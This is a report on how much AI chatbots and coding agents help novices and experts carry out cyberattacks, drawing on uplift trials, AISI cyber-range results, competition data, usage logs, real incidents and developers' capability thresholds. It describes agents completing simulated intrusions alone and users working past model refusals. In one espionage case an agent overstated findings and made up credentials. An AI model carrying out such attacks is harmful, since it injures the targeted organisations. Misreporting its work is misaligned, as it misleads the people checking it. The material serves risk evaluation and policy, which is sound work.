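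## A randomised cyber trial and its repeat with AI agents

In computer security, researchers can safely test a whole task, because participants can attack a practice system that nobody relies on. The work takes no physical skill, and researchers don't have to judge whether a written plan would succeed. Many of these tests are capture-the-flag challenges, in which a participant breaks into the system to retrieve a hidden piece of text, the flag. A correct flag proves success, so even a novice can tell whether an attempt worked.

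### Novices and technical users with chatbots

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) commissioned the research organisation RAND to find out how much AI helps would-be attackers who are not experts. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 157 participants, run from September 2025 to January 2026. Participants had eight hours. Half could use AI chatbots, with models including o3, GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the other half worked without AI.

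The researchers compared novices with technical participants, some of whom had a background in cybersecurity. Most of the technical group were probably intermediate practitioners, since RAND wanted to study attackers below the level of expert offensive researchers. The trial therefore doesn't show what an expert could have done with the same chatbots.

Each of the three challenges was a chain of questions that led through a complete attack. On the easiest, AI access raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among technical participants. Almost nobody finished the harder challenges, with or without AI. Most of the uplift estimates were not statistically significant.

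A rough calculation with partly invented inputs shows how uncertain such figures are. Suppose that novices made up half of the participants, with about 39 given AI and 39 not, and that AI raised their completion rate from 20 to 38 per cent. The 95 per cent confidence interval for that 18-point gain would run from a loss of 2 points to a gain of 38. The comparison between novices and technical participants is less certain. If AI raised the technical group's rate from 50 to 55 per cent, the novices' gain would be 13 points larger, with an interval from −17 to 43. RAND would have needed about 1,660 participants for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real 13-point difference.

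The larger gain for novices fits the reverse-engineering experiment, where AI also helped novices more than experts. In the five-step example, though, the intermediate practitioner gained the most in percentage points. Many technical participants may have been able to finish the easiest challenge without AI, which would leave little room for it to help them.

The harder challenges were the best place to see whether technical knowledge can make up for a chatbot's errors, but both groups completed almost none of them. Within eight hours, technical users could not make up for everything the 2025 chatbots lacked. They may still have corrected many more errors than the novices did before failing, but completion rates would not show this.

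Among people who completed a challenge, novices were 2.2 times faster with AI than without it, and technical participants were 1.4 times faster. These differences were not statistically significant either. Excluding people who failed could also understate the gain for novices. If AI helped some weaker novices finish, those who finished with AI were less able on average than those who finished without it, and the real speedup could be larger than 2.2 times.

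The models also refused at least one query from half of the participants who had AI, and 40 per cent of those participants needed three or more follow-ups. In the Active Site laboratory trial, by contrast, the chatbots ran without their usual filters. Safeguards may therefore explain some of the missing uplift in the RAND trial. A developer who cited the trial in an inability argument would be counting the effect of those safeguards as a weakness of the model.

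### Help in starting and help in execution

AI helped novices most with the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift because AI access gave people some combination of basic skills and motivation to continue. They contrast it with "execution" uplift, which would improve performance on every question.

A made-up example shows how much the distinction matters. Suppose a novice without AI answers the first question 40 per cent of the time and each later question 60 per cent of the time.

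| Help from AI | First question | Each later question | Finish a five-question chain | Finish a ten-question chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 60% | 5% | 0.4% |
| In starting only | 80% | 60% | 10% | 0.8% |
| In starting and execution | 80% | 80% | 33% | 11% |

Help in starting doubles the completion rate however long the chain of questions is. It adds 40 points on the first question but only 5 points to the completion rate for five questions. The benefit of help in execution compounds from one question to the next, so the two kinds of help together multiply the completion rate by about 6 for five questions and about 27 for ten.

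Help with execution is also harder to measure. Only participants who get through the early questions reach the later ones, so the later questions produce less data. If AI helps weaker participants get that far, they may do worse on the later questions than stronger participants who got there without it, which would hide some of the help they received.

RAND's results show where novices gained but not which errors they missed, so any link to particular AI weaknesses is an inference. The first steps of an attack probably vary less between target systems, so a chatbot could explain them from general knowledge. Later steps depend on what the person has already found, and a novice may leave out details that the chatbot needs, as people in the medical trial did. If the chatbot then settles on a wrong explanation, its advice can still sound reasonable, and the novice may follow it for hours. Novices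 could probably make up for visible failures in the early steps, but not for silent errors, a wrongly framed problem or a chatbot losing track of the work in later ones.

The beginners in the Active Site trial likewise got further with chatbots without clearly finishing more often.

Motivation is harder to fit into the model because the model has no term for giving up. A volunteer may stop where a determined attacker would carry on, so encouragement from AI would help the determined attacker less. But AI might also keep a less determined attacker going, and Aguirre and colleagues advise companies to prepare for attackers who persist longer.

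They also recommend that researchers measure uplift on the steps that hold people back most. If a novice succeeds at one step 5 per cent of the time and at every other step 90 per cent of the time, doubling the success rate at the hard step doubles the completion rate. Raising the success rate at one of the easier steps to 100 per cent increases the completion rate by only about a ninth. A trial that reports average uplift across all the steps could miss the change that matters most.

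### The same challenges with coding agents

In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, using the Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models. The agent solved every challenge in under an hour, and the model usage cost less than $20 in total. The researchers included no meaningful cyber knowledge in their prompts and stepped in only to work around processes that had hung.

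The only weakness users had to make up for was a hung process, which many novices could handle because the failure is visible. Sperisen and colleagues conclude that anyone who can install Claude Code can now solve challenges that neither novices nor technical users could solve with 2025 chatbots. Some people may still find the installation daunting, but a chatbot can help with it.

Unlike a chatbot, an agent reads the target system's responses directly and can use them to try again when something fails. It does much of the detecting and repairing of errors that, in this reference's model, the person does, so the person's expertise can add less.

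Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an agent gets each step of the five-step task right 95 per cent of the time after checking its own work. It completes the whole task 77 per cent of the time alone, 79 per cent with the novice and 93 per cent with the expert. The gap between expert and novice shrinks from nearly 50 points in the original example to 14. If the remaining failures are visible enough for the novice to repair half of them, the novice succeeds 88 per cent of the time and the gap falls to 5 points.

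Uplift increases as the system improves, even though people have fewer errors to correct. In this example, the novice gains more than the expert. The novice completes the task 1 per cent of the time alone, so working with this agent adds about 78 percentage points, compared with 14 in the original example. The expert gains about 43 points, up from 13.

Capture-the-flag challenges suit agents particularly well because the agent can check for itself whether it has found the flag. A failed laboratory test, as in the Active Site cloning task, may not show what went wrong. An agent that can't easily check its steps will probably leave more unnoticed errors for a person to catch, so RAND's result may not apply to laboratory work.

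### The operator, the model and the interface

RAND's researchers ran the agent themselves, on challenges they already knew people could solve, rather than randomly assigning novices to use it. They could keep their knowledge out of the prompts, but they may still have used it to decide when a process had hung or whether the agent was on the right track. The repeat therefore does not measure how often novices succeed with agents. It is closer to the system-alone condition that Vaccaro and colleagues recommend, though it used newer models than the trial did.

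The runs were not all independent either. Sperisen and colleagues saw one model use progress that a different model had already made on the same target, which saved time and money.

*Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026) studies one real novice working with a cyber agent. Over almost a year, this person learned to use the agent and then attempted five challenges from a past competition, for comparison with 29 people who had competed in it. Someone who practises for a year doesn't remain a novice, so the study can't separate the agent's help from the person's own learning.

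Both the model and the interface changed between RAND's two studies. To separate their effects, researchers would also have to test the 2025 models as agents and the 2026 models as chatbots. Other evidence suggests that both changes mattered.

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* isolates the effect of better models, because AISI kept the simple agent software and the limit on model usage the same. AISI estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80 per cent of the time at cyber tasks that take human experts 16 minutes. Claude Mythos Preview completed all six of AISI's longest tasks, each estimated to take an expert at least eight hours, on every attempt. Before Mythos Preview, AISI had estimated that the length of task models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, that length would have roughly tripled between August 2025 and April 2026,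 the dates RAND gives for the chatbots and the agents in its trial and repeat.

The interface can also make a large difference. According to the UK AI Security Institute's trends report, the best agent software in late 2024 raised the average success rate on a software engineering benchmark by almost 40 per cent, compared with the best model using minimal tools. That advantage has since narrowed. The report also found that by late 2025, models could complete about half of apprentice-level cyber tasks, which call for less than a year of experience. A trial with agents at that time might therefore have found more uplift than RAND's trial with chatbots.

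RAND's targets were also passive, with nobody watching for attacks or responding to them. Sperisen and colleagues point out that AI may help defenders too, which tests of attack alone do not measure.

### Where agents working alone still failed

AISI tests agents on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an attack takes many connected steps. One range, The Last Ones, represents a company network and has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. Another, Cooling Tower, focuses on industrial systems. Zero Energy, the hardest, has stronger security and no planted way in.

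| Range | Results reported | Model | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | May 2026 | Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | None |
| Cooling Tower | May 2026 | Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | December 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
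| Zero Energy | December 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed |
| Zero Energy | December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* gives an average of 22 steps per run on The Last Ones. Three of the ten runs completed all 32 steps, so the seven that failed must have averaged about 18, just over halfway. A person with the right knowledge could help most at the point where those runs stopped making progress. If an expert had helped half of them finish, the success rate would have risen from 30 to 65 per cent.

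On Cooling Tower, the first version of Mythos Preview got stuck in the ordinary IT sections, so AISI warns that its failure doesn't necessarily show that it is bad at attacking industrial systems. A user who got it past those sections might find out what it could do later in the task.

A user without expertise can also make up for some failures by retrying. With a 30 per cent success rate per attempt, three independent attempts have a 66 per cent chance of at least one success. Agents were still getting further on The Last Ones as they approached the limit of 100 million tokens per run, so a higher limit might have been enough to complete some of the failed runs.

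The benefit of a user's expertise may also last only until the next model arrives. By May, the newer version of Mythos Preview was completing The Last Ones in six of ten runs without help, about the rate the original might have reached with the expert in this illustration. But each version had only ten runs, so chance could explain much of the difference between them.

By December, the newest models no longer needed human help on these tests. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models solved the range unaided in every completed run. The run counts, given in Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, are small, and 12 successes out of 12 are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 74 per cent. Because of a setup error, the models also started with more access to internal systems than AISI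 had intended.

GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). AISI noted that a person steering the agent could improve the results, but it did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker. The success rate was so high that a person could add little except speed or a better chance of avoiding detection.

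A person could help GPT-5.6 Sol more, which never solved Zero Energy. It might have succeeded if an expert had redirected it whenever it got stuck, as might the system in the five-step example that could never do the last step.

Experts can also gain from agents on work they already understand. When AISI engineers used several frontier models to examine one of their own systems, one model found a weakness that involved five steps, for less than £150. The engineers could follow the route but found it unintuitive, and they thought a routine review would have been unlikely to reveal it. The exercise had no comparison group, so it doesn't show how much the models added or how many of the models' mistakes the engineers corrected.

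None of these range results shows whether an agent could get past a capable security team. The Last Ones and Cooling Tower had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alerts. Zero Energy had automated protection, but no people or AI systems responding to the attack. AISI also switched off the Astra models' cyber safeguards, so users of the public versions would not get the same help.

Avoiding detection was a weak point for the same generation of models. In September 2026, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, reported an average success rate of 100 per cent on two other groups of short cyber tasks but only 52 per cent on evasion, compared with 51 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also reported that GPT-6 Astra did not succeed against fully hardened targets. The model later solved AISI's hardened range in every completed run, so whether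 it succeeds against hardened targets depends on what the testers count as hardened and how much access the model has at the start.

Attackers often don't know they have been detected, because defenders can watch an intruder for some time without reacting. An expert may know which actions attract attention, but a novice may see no sign that anything is wrong. Tests without defenders therefore leave out a weakness for which expertise could still matter a great deal. Sperisen and colleagues want future tests to include active defenders, although such tests cost more to build and their results depend on the defenders' skill.

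The UK's National Cyber Security Centre likewise cautions that the Zero Energy result is not evidence that a model could evade a capable security team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. But the centre also thinks the simulated network may be more secure than many real company networks. On a network that nobody monitors, a novice with an agent may not need an expert's skill at avoiding detection.

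## Evidence from competitions, usage records and real attacks

RAND's researchers ran the coding agent themselves, so their repeat did not show how people with different levels of skill would do with one. Competitions, usage logs and reports of real attacks offer some evidence on this, and they cover many more people than the trials did. But those people chose whether to use AI, so those who used it may already have differed from those who didn't.

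### A competition between teams with and without AI

Hack The Box, a company that sells cybersecurity training, held a three-day capture-the-flag competition in November 2025. The company's *Stop hiring like it's 2025* compares the 120 teams that used AI agents with the 958 that did not, counting only teams that attempted at least one of the 36 challenges.

The title of IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) fairly describes how fast the teams worked, but not how many challenges they solved.

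| Teams compared | Solve rate with AI, relative to without | Speed with AI, relative to without |
|---|---|---|
| All teams | 3.2 times as high | 1.4 times as fast |
| Elite teams | 1.7 times as high (top 5 per cent) | 4.1 times as fast |
| Lower-ranked teams | The largest advantage of any group | 12.5% slower among the weaker performers |

Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* reports that teams with AI had an advantage in solve rate that was largest among lower-ranked teams and narrowed steadily as skill increased. About 73 per cent of the teams with AI finished at least one challenge, compared with 46 per cent of those without it. In RAND's trial, too, AI raised the completion rate more for novices than for technical participants.

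The results on speed are harder to reconcile, since novices who finished RAND's easiest challenge seemed to gain more speed than technical participants did. Hack The Box attributes its weaker teams' results on speed to unproductive loops that they failed to stop. AI may also have helped these teams solve challenges they would otherwise have given up on, and these took longer.

Hack The Box appears to have grouped teams by their competition results, not by skill measured beforehand. If AI helped a weak team reach the middle of the rankings, that team would no longer count as low-ranked. The low-ranked teams with AI would then be mainly those that AI had helped least, whatever their training. The 12.5 per cent figure is therefore weak evidence that AI slows novices down.

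Results by challenge difficulty don't show that mid-career staff gain most from AI. Teams with AI solved more than twice as many of the easiest challenges as teams without it, 3.9 times as many of the medium ones and 3.0 times as many of the hard ones. Hack The Box links the peak to mid-career analysts because they often do work of medium difficulty. But teams of every skill level could attempt the medium challenges, so the peak doesn't measure how much people of medium skill gain.

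Hack The Box's *The AI-Accelerated Cyber Team* reports that the best human-only team solved all 36 challenges and the best team with AI solved 32. There were three challenges that no team with AI solved. An expert who could solve them unaided should have been able to help an agent do so, but perhaps no such expert was on a team with AI. There were eight times as many human-only teams, so they were more likely to include the best players. The report's comparison of the top 5 per cent also includes only about six teams with AI, if it means the top 5 per cent of each group.

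AI's advantage among lower-ranked teams may partly reflect motivation. Setting up an agent takes some effort, whereas a human-only team could try one challenge out of curiosity, leave and still be counted in the results. More than half of the human-only teams completed no challenges. If many of them were casual entrants, the results would make AI look more useful to weak teams than it was.

In a second competition, in 2026, 17 of the top 25 teams had registered an account for an AI agent, compared with 16 of the next 75. This suggests that strong teams are more likely to adopt agents, but Hack The Box acknowledges that it does not prove the agents made those teams better. Agent accounts submitted only 4.2 per cent of the correct flags, although people may also have used AI through their own accounts.

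The company also has a commercial interest in its conclusion that employers should keep their experts and train staff to work with AI. The solve rates could equally support the view that AI makes expertise less important.

### How people supervise coding agents

In February 2026, Anthropic published a study of Claude Code logs that compared new and experienced users. New users let the agent run without approving any of its actions in about 20 per cent of sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Among people who had used it for roughly 750 sessions, the figure was over 40 per cent. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of work steps compared with 5 per cent for new users.

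Anthropic's explanation is that beginners approve each action in advance and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. Part of the change may come from users changing their settings. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a repost of the study, notes that Claude Code asked for approval of every action by default.

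Users can approve an action without checking it. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reported that users approve 97 per cent of the agent's requests for permission, and suggested that manual review can become a habit. Most requests are probably routine, but if more than 3 per cent contained a mistake, users must have approved some of the mistakes. The company has since made a mode with less manual review the default on most plans, so the February figures no longer describe how a typical beginner works.

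These figures measure experience by time spent with the tool, not by knowledge of the subject. Someone with 750 sessions may still be a novice in the subject. People who got poor results may also have stopped using the tool long before their 750th session.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) comes closer to measuring subject knowledge. It covers about 400,000 sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. Claude read each transcript and rated the user's expertise in that task on a five-point scale. The ratings depended on how precisely the user gave directions, what they asked the agent to verify, and whether the user corrected the agent or the reverse.

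Claude also judged whether each session succeeded. A success counted as "verified" only if there was also hard evidence, such as passing tests, saved work or the user's explicit confirmation. A session counted as in trouble if the transcript contained clear signs of failure, such as errors, repeated attempts or a frustrated user.

| Outcome | Novices | More expert users |
|---|---|---|
| Verified success, all sessions | 15% | 28–33% (intermediate and above) |
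| At least partial success, all sessions | 77% | 91–92% (intermediate and above) |
| Verified success after trouble | 4% | 15% (experts) |
| At least partial success after trouble | 60% | 80–81% (intermediate and above) |
| Gave up after trouble, with no code written | 19% | 5–7% (everyone else) |

These figures compare sessions matched by kind of work, estimated value, subject, month and the user's broad occupational group. Experts reached verified success about twice as often as novices overall, but nearly four times as often in sessions where something had gone wrong. The success rates in those sessions are the closest measure in these records of *dr*, the chance that a person detects and repairs an error. They suggest that much of the value of expertise comes from repairing errors.

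Most of the improvement came between novice and intermediate, and the gap between intermediate and expert was modest. In the five-step example, the expert succeeded more than twice as often as the intermediate practitioner, so the example probably overstates what advanced training adds to a working knowledge of the subject, at least for everyday coding.

Knowing how to program mattered less than knowing the subject. Among sessions that produced code, 34 per cent of those run by people in software jobs were verified successes, compared with 29 per cent for everyone else. A biologist who can't program may therefore get more from a coding agent on a biological problem than a programmer who knows no biology.

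However, the link between expertise and success is partly built into the method. Catching an error makes a user look more expert and also makes the session more likely to succeed. Errors that leave no sign in the transcript could bias the results the other way, because a session in which a novice accepts a wrong result and thanks the agent may count as a verified success.

The logs also contain no sessions without AI, so they can't show how much an agent helps novices or experts. Anthropic's results therefore don't contradict the finding that novices often gain the most.

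### What attackers did and what they left to AI

In a real attack, the target isn't designed to be solvable, and mistakes can have consequences for the attacker. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation by a group that the company calls GTG-1002 and believes is sponsored by the Chinese state. The group targeted about 30 organisations, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

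Claude Code did an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. People chose the targets, approved each move to a more serious stage and decided what data to keep. In the two examples Anthropic describes, the agent worked for one to six hours, and a person then reviewed its findings for two to 20 minutes.

The agent frequently overstated its findings and sometimes made up data. For example, it claimed to have obtained login details that did not work, and presented publicly available information as an important discovery. Anthropic says the operators therefore had to check every claimed result carefully, and calls this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

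A novice could catch some of these false claims more easily than others. Trying the login details is enough to find out whether they work, but recognising that a supposed secret is already public takes some knowledge of the target, especially in a review that lasts a few minutes. The case shows that the group needed to check the agent's work, but not how well the group checked it, because Anthropic does not report how many false claims the operators caught.

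A less skilled attacker had more trouble. AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026) describes a Russian-speaking individual or small group who broke into more than 600 network devices in over 55 countries in about five weeks. Amazon rated the attacker's own technical ability as low to medium. The attacker got plans, commands and software from at least two commercial AI services, and used the second for help moving further into a network.

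The commands were technically accurate, but the attacker struggled whenever a target differed from the plan. They could not work out why an attempt had failed or devise another approach. They recorded repeated failures in their own notes, and when they met stronger defences, they moved on to easier targets.

In terms of the model, this attacker had a low *dr* but could make up for it with very many attempts. Someone who succeeds against 1 per cent of targets will break into about ten if they try 1,000. An AI system's inability to deal with the unexpected would therefore give some protection to a particular well-defended organisation, but much less to poorly defended organisations as a group. A developer who tests an AI system only on hard targets could miss the harm to poorly defended ones.

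In more recent cases, the attacker's own skill seems to have mattered less. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers operations between December 2025 and August 2026, lists "Sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers" as one of the trends. In one operation, a lone French-speaking activist gained internal access to at least 14 of 42 organisations. In another group of cases, criminals gave AI agents general goals and often may not have understood the systems they were attacking.

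These attackers could leave more of the adapting to AI. Their agents examined the target, acted and tried again, whereas Amazon's attacker seems to have relied more on plans and commands that the attacker had to adapt. This resembles the difference between RAND's trial with chatbots and its repeat with an agent. But the cases also involved different targets and AI systems, so the change to agents may not be the main reason these attackers could leave more to AI.

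An attacker who works alone or is still a student may also be skilled. A trained operator and a beginner with a very capable agent could leave similar traces. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* (2026) highlights an operation run partly by Chinese undergraduates. According to Anthropic, they were studying computing, and one had interned at a security company and was interviewing for a job in offensive operations. By this reference's definitions, that student was at least an intermediate practitioner.

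Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025) describes a clearer case of low skill, in which a criminal with only basic coding skills sold AI-generated ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until they pay. This person got further with AI than Amazon's findings might suggest. But selling ransomware is different from using it, because the buyer has to make it work against a particular target.

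Across its 2026 cyber cases, Anthropic found that people still chose the targets, reviewed the results and decided how to profit from them. Some of these tasks need little technical knowledge, but reviewing the results could need a lot.

### Who appears in the records

Investigators mostly see attackers who got far enough to be noticed. A novice who gives up after an hour, or whose requests the model refuses, is unlikely to become a case study. Anthropic says the cases in its 2026 report are the most notable and novel activity it has found, not typical misuse. These cases can show that a certain kind of person succeeded at least once, but not how often such people succeed.

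Carelessness can bias the evidence in the opposite direction, because it makes less skilled attackers easier to study. Amazon learned so much about the attacker it investigated because they had left plans, code and victims' data on a publicly accessible server. A more skilled person might have left much less to find.

A count of known attacks can hide how much more likely experts are to succeed than novices. In an example with invented numbers, 1,000 novices and 50 experts attempt attacks with AI, and 1 per cent of the novices (ten people) and 40 per cent of the experts (20 people) succeed. If investigators discover 80 per cent of the novices' successes but only 20 per cent of the experts', they will find eight novices and four experts. Two-thirds of the known cases would involve novices, even though an expert was 40 times as likely to succeed.

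In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They chose accounts with enough detail to classify, so even this large sample probably leaves out many people who tried briefly and stopped. They scored each account's risk by the user's apparent intent and skill, how much the model could contribute, and the actual or potential harm.

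The users' technical skill was only weakly correlated with the rest of the score (0.28), accounting for about 8 per cent of the variation. This might mean that AI lets unskilled people do dangerous things, but the correlation would also be weakened by errors in the skill grades, which Claude assigned from the users' prompts and use of tools. A high score can reflect potential harm, so it doesn't show that an attack worked.

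The share of accounts with at least a medium risk score rose from 33 per cent in the first half of the year to 56 per cent in the second. Guru and colleagues report that more low- and mid-skill users were turning to AI during live operations, not just to prepare for them. They acknowledge that better detection may explain some of the increase.

An attacker's skill is hard to judge even in a detailed investigation, because the evidence for it is often the attack itself. Amazon based its rating of the attacker's ability partly on their failure to adapt, so using the same case as evidence that people with low ability fail to adapt would be circular. An independent measure, such as the person's training or earlier work without AI, would avoid this problem, but investigators rarely have one.

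The known cases in biology involve trained people. Anthropic describes five in which working scientists used its models for work that could support the development of biological weapons. The company does not claim that they intended harm. It says that the safeguards on its older models mainly aimed to prevent uplift to novices. Five cases chosen by the company can't show that scientists are more likely than novices to misuse a model, but they show that some trained people seek this kind of help.

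None of the attack cases has a control group, so investigators at Anthropic have to estimate how much AI helped by judging what the attackers would have done without it. They say, for instance, that campaigns now run by individuals would have needed many skilled operators a year earlier. That may be right, but it compares one person using AI with a team working without it.

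## Which users published thresholds and safety cases name

A capability threshold is a stated level of capability at which a developer must add safeguards or restrict a model. In 2025, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed twelve developers with published safety policies, and thresholds were one of the elements the policies shared. Many thresholds describe the person using the model, for example as a novice or an expert. When a developer makes an inability argument, which claims that a model is too weak to reach such a threshold, the argument covers only the kind of user described, and other people may be able to do more with the same model.

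### The user in each threshold

Developers' biology thresholds mostly assume a user without expertise. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members develop AI, describes this focus on "non-expert uplift" as an emerging consensus in *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025).

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels, High and Critical. A model that reaches High needs strong safeguards before release. A model that reaches Critical also needs them during development, and OpenAI commits to halting development until it has specified those safeguards. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and EU requirements, repeats most of the wording but has three tiers. Amazon's *Frontier Model Safety Framework* has one threshold for each kind of harm.

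| Threshold | Assumed user | User's resources | Help the model must give | Evidence accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI High, biology and chemistry | A "novice", meaning anyone with "a basic relevant technical background" | Not stated | Meaningful help, beyond the tools of 2021, that enables the user to create a known threat | Proxy tests, expert red-teaming, outside evaluations |
| OpenAI Critical, biology and chemistry | An expert, or nobody | Not stated for the expert; tools and equipment if the model works alone | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or does all the technical work itself | As above |
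| OpenAI High, cyber | Nobody in the 2025 framework; "small organizations" in the later tiers | Not stated | Automates whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, or the discovery and use of relevant weaknesses | As above |
| OpenAI Critical, cyber | Nobody, or someone who only sets a goal | Software tools for the model | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many hardened systems, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack | As above |
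| Amazon, CBRN weapons | A "non-subject matter expert" | Not stated | Expert-level interactive instruction that enables the user to "reliably produce and deploy" a weapon | Benchmarks, expert red-teaming, uplift studies |
| Amazon, cyber | A "moderately skilled actor", for example with undergraduate-level knowledge of offensive cyber work | Not stated | Enables the user to discover valuable new weaknesses and automate their exploitation | As above |

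The evidence listed for OpenAI comes from its governance framework. OpenAI judges all the evidence together, and Amazon expects that one evaluation will rarely be enough.

Neither company states how much time or money the user has, although two people with the same degree could differ greatly in both. Researchers have to set these limits themselves when they design a test. In Amazon's study of CBRN plans, Gupta and colleagues gave the imagined attacker a budget of $7,500 for the chemical, biological and radiological scenarios and $75,000 for the nuclear one.

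The scale of harm varies too. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers harms that kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI's governance framework includes incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, and in most of Amazon's scenarios the goal was 100 or more casualties. A user who could cause the smaller harms with a model's help might still be unable to cause the largest.

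The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) reports an emerging consensus among member companies on core cyber thresholds, but OpenAI's and Amazon's published wording still differs. OpenAI's refers to a small organisation, which might employ several trained people, whereas Amazon's example is one person with an undergraduate's knowledge.

OpenAI clearly assumes trained users in a third category, AI self-improvement. A model reaches the High threshold in that category if it helps OpenAI's own researchers as much as giving each of them a capable mid-career research engineer would. So a developer can base a threshold on how much experts gain, though biology thresholds at the lower level rarely do this.

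Other companies have described users by their education or resources. In the older frameworks that Gupta and colleagues compared, Anthropic referred to undergraduate-level education, while Google DeepMind, which calls its thresholds critical capability levels, included medium-resourced actors. A user may have the education without the resources, or the reverse. Both companies have since revised their policies.

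### Changes since August 2026

In August, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework after its Astra model neared the Critical level in cyber. OpenAI was still applying the existing level two weeks later, when *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, announced that Astra was the company's first model to meet the Critical threshold. According to OpenAI, earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, had reached only High.

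The announcement describes Critical as working "without a person guiding each step". The framework is stricter, requiring the model to find and exploit flaws "without human intervention". In RAND's repeat of its cyber trial, researchers intervened only to work around hung processes, so a run like that could meet the announcement's wording but not the framework's.

Under either wording, this part of the Critical level describes the system working alone, so a model can fall short of it but come close with a skilled user's help. This may have been true of GPT-5.6 Sol on the hardest of AISI's simulated networks. OpenAI's rules already required safeguards for Sol because it had reached High. The risk is that those safeguards would be weaker than the ones OpenAI requires for a model that does the same work unaided.

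OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes new safety cases and a safety review before a model moves to each new stage of development or release. For its strongest models, the company now relies on isolation, monitoring, safeguards and evidence of good behaviour. In April 2025, it said that until then it had been confident its models were safe to release because of their limitations. OpenAI still needs an inability argument for any threshold it believes a model has not reached, such as Critical in biology.

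### Where an expert falls between two tiers

OpenAI's governance framework puts a model in its lowest CBRN tier if the model gives experts only minor uplift or lowers barriers for them, for example by providing general information that an expert has to interpret before anyone can act on it. The middle tier covers models that help novices create known threats, and the top tier covers models that help experts develop new ones.

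No tier clearly describes a model that helps experts a lot with a known threat but helps novices very little, though the phrase about lowering barriers for experts could place it in the lowest tier. Such a model is plausible because experts can make up for errors that would stop a novice.

Whether OpenAI's High level covers intermediate practitioners depends on how the company reads "novice". Someone with a basic relevant technical background could be an intermediate practitioner by this report's definition. If OpenAI tests people like that, the High level covers the group with the largest percentage-point gain in the original example. If it tests complete beginners instead, it could miss that gain.

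OpenAI has some protection against such gaps. It treats the capability found in a single round of testing as a minimum, since later tools and techniques may bring out more. It has also treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out. But these precautions apply to the thresholds as written, so they help less with users whom no threshold describes.

### From a risk model to a claim about uplift

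The 2024 safety case template by Goemans and colleagues shows how a developer could argue that a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. It divides cyberattacks into familiar and new kinds. Developers can't list the new kinds in advance, so for those the template relies on monitoring after release and on plans to respond quickly. The argument for the familiar kinds has three steps.

First, the developer describes risk models, each of which combines an attacker, a method and a target. In the worked example, a technical non-expert uses the AI system to find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure. Goemans and colleagues define a technical non-expert as someone with technical experience but little or no knowledge of cybersecurity, such as a data analyst. They assume this person has a budget of up to $1,000 and several weeks to work.

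Next, the developer chooses proxy tasks. The example uses two sets of capture-the-flag challenges, one for finding weaknesses and one for exploiting them. To interpret the scores, the developer needs to know how well different attackers would do with only an internet search. The template has seven tiers of attacker:

- non-technical novice
- technical non-expert
- cybersecurity apprentice, with one to three years of professional experience
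- cybersecurity practitioner, with three to ten years
- cybersecurity expert
- moderately resourced state
- well-resourced state, which may spend up to $1 billion and several years on one operation

Finally, the developer measures how much the system helps users. Testers can run it alone, run it with some human guidance, or give it to people in an uplift trial. The safety case holds if the technical non-expert, with the system's help, can't match the unaided score of an apprentice or anyone more skilled. The developer also has to show that the testers elicited the system's capabilities as fully as the risk model requires. Elicitation can be less thorough if the attacker is an amateur than if it is a state, which might have better training data than the testers.

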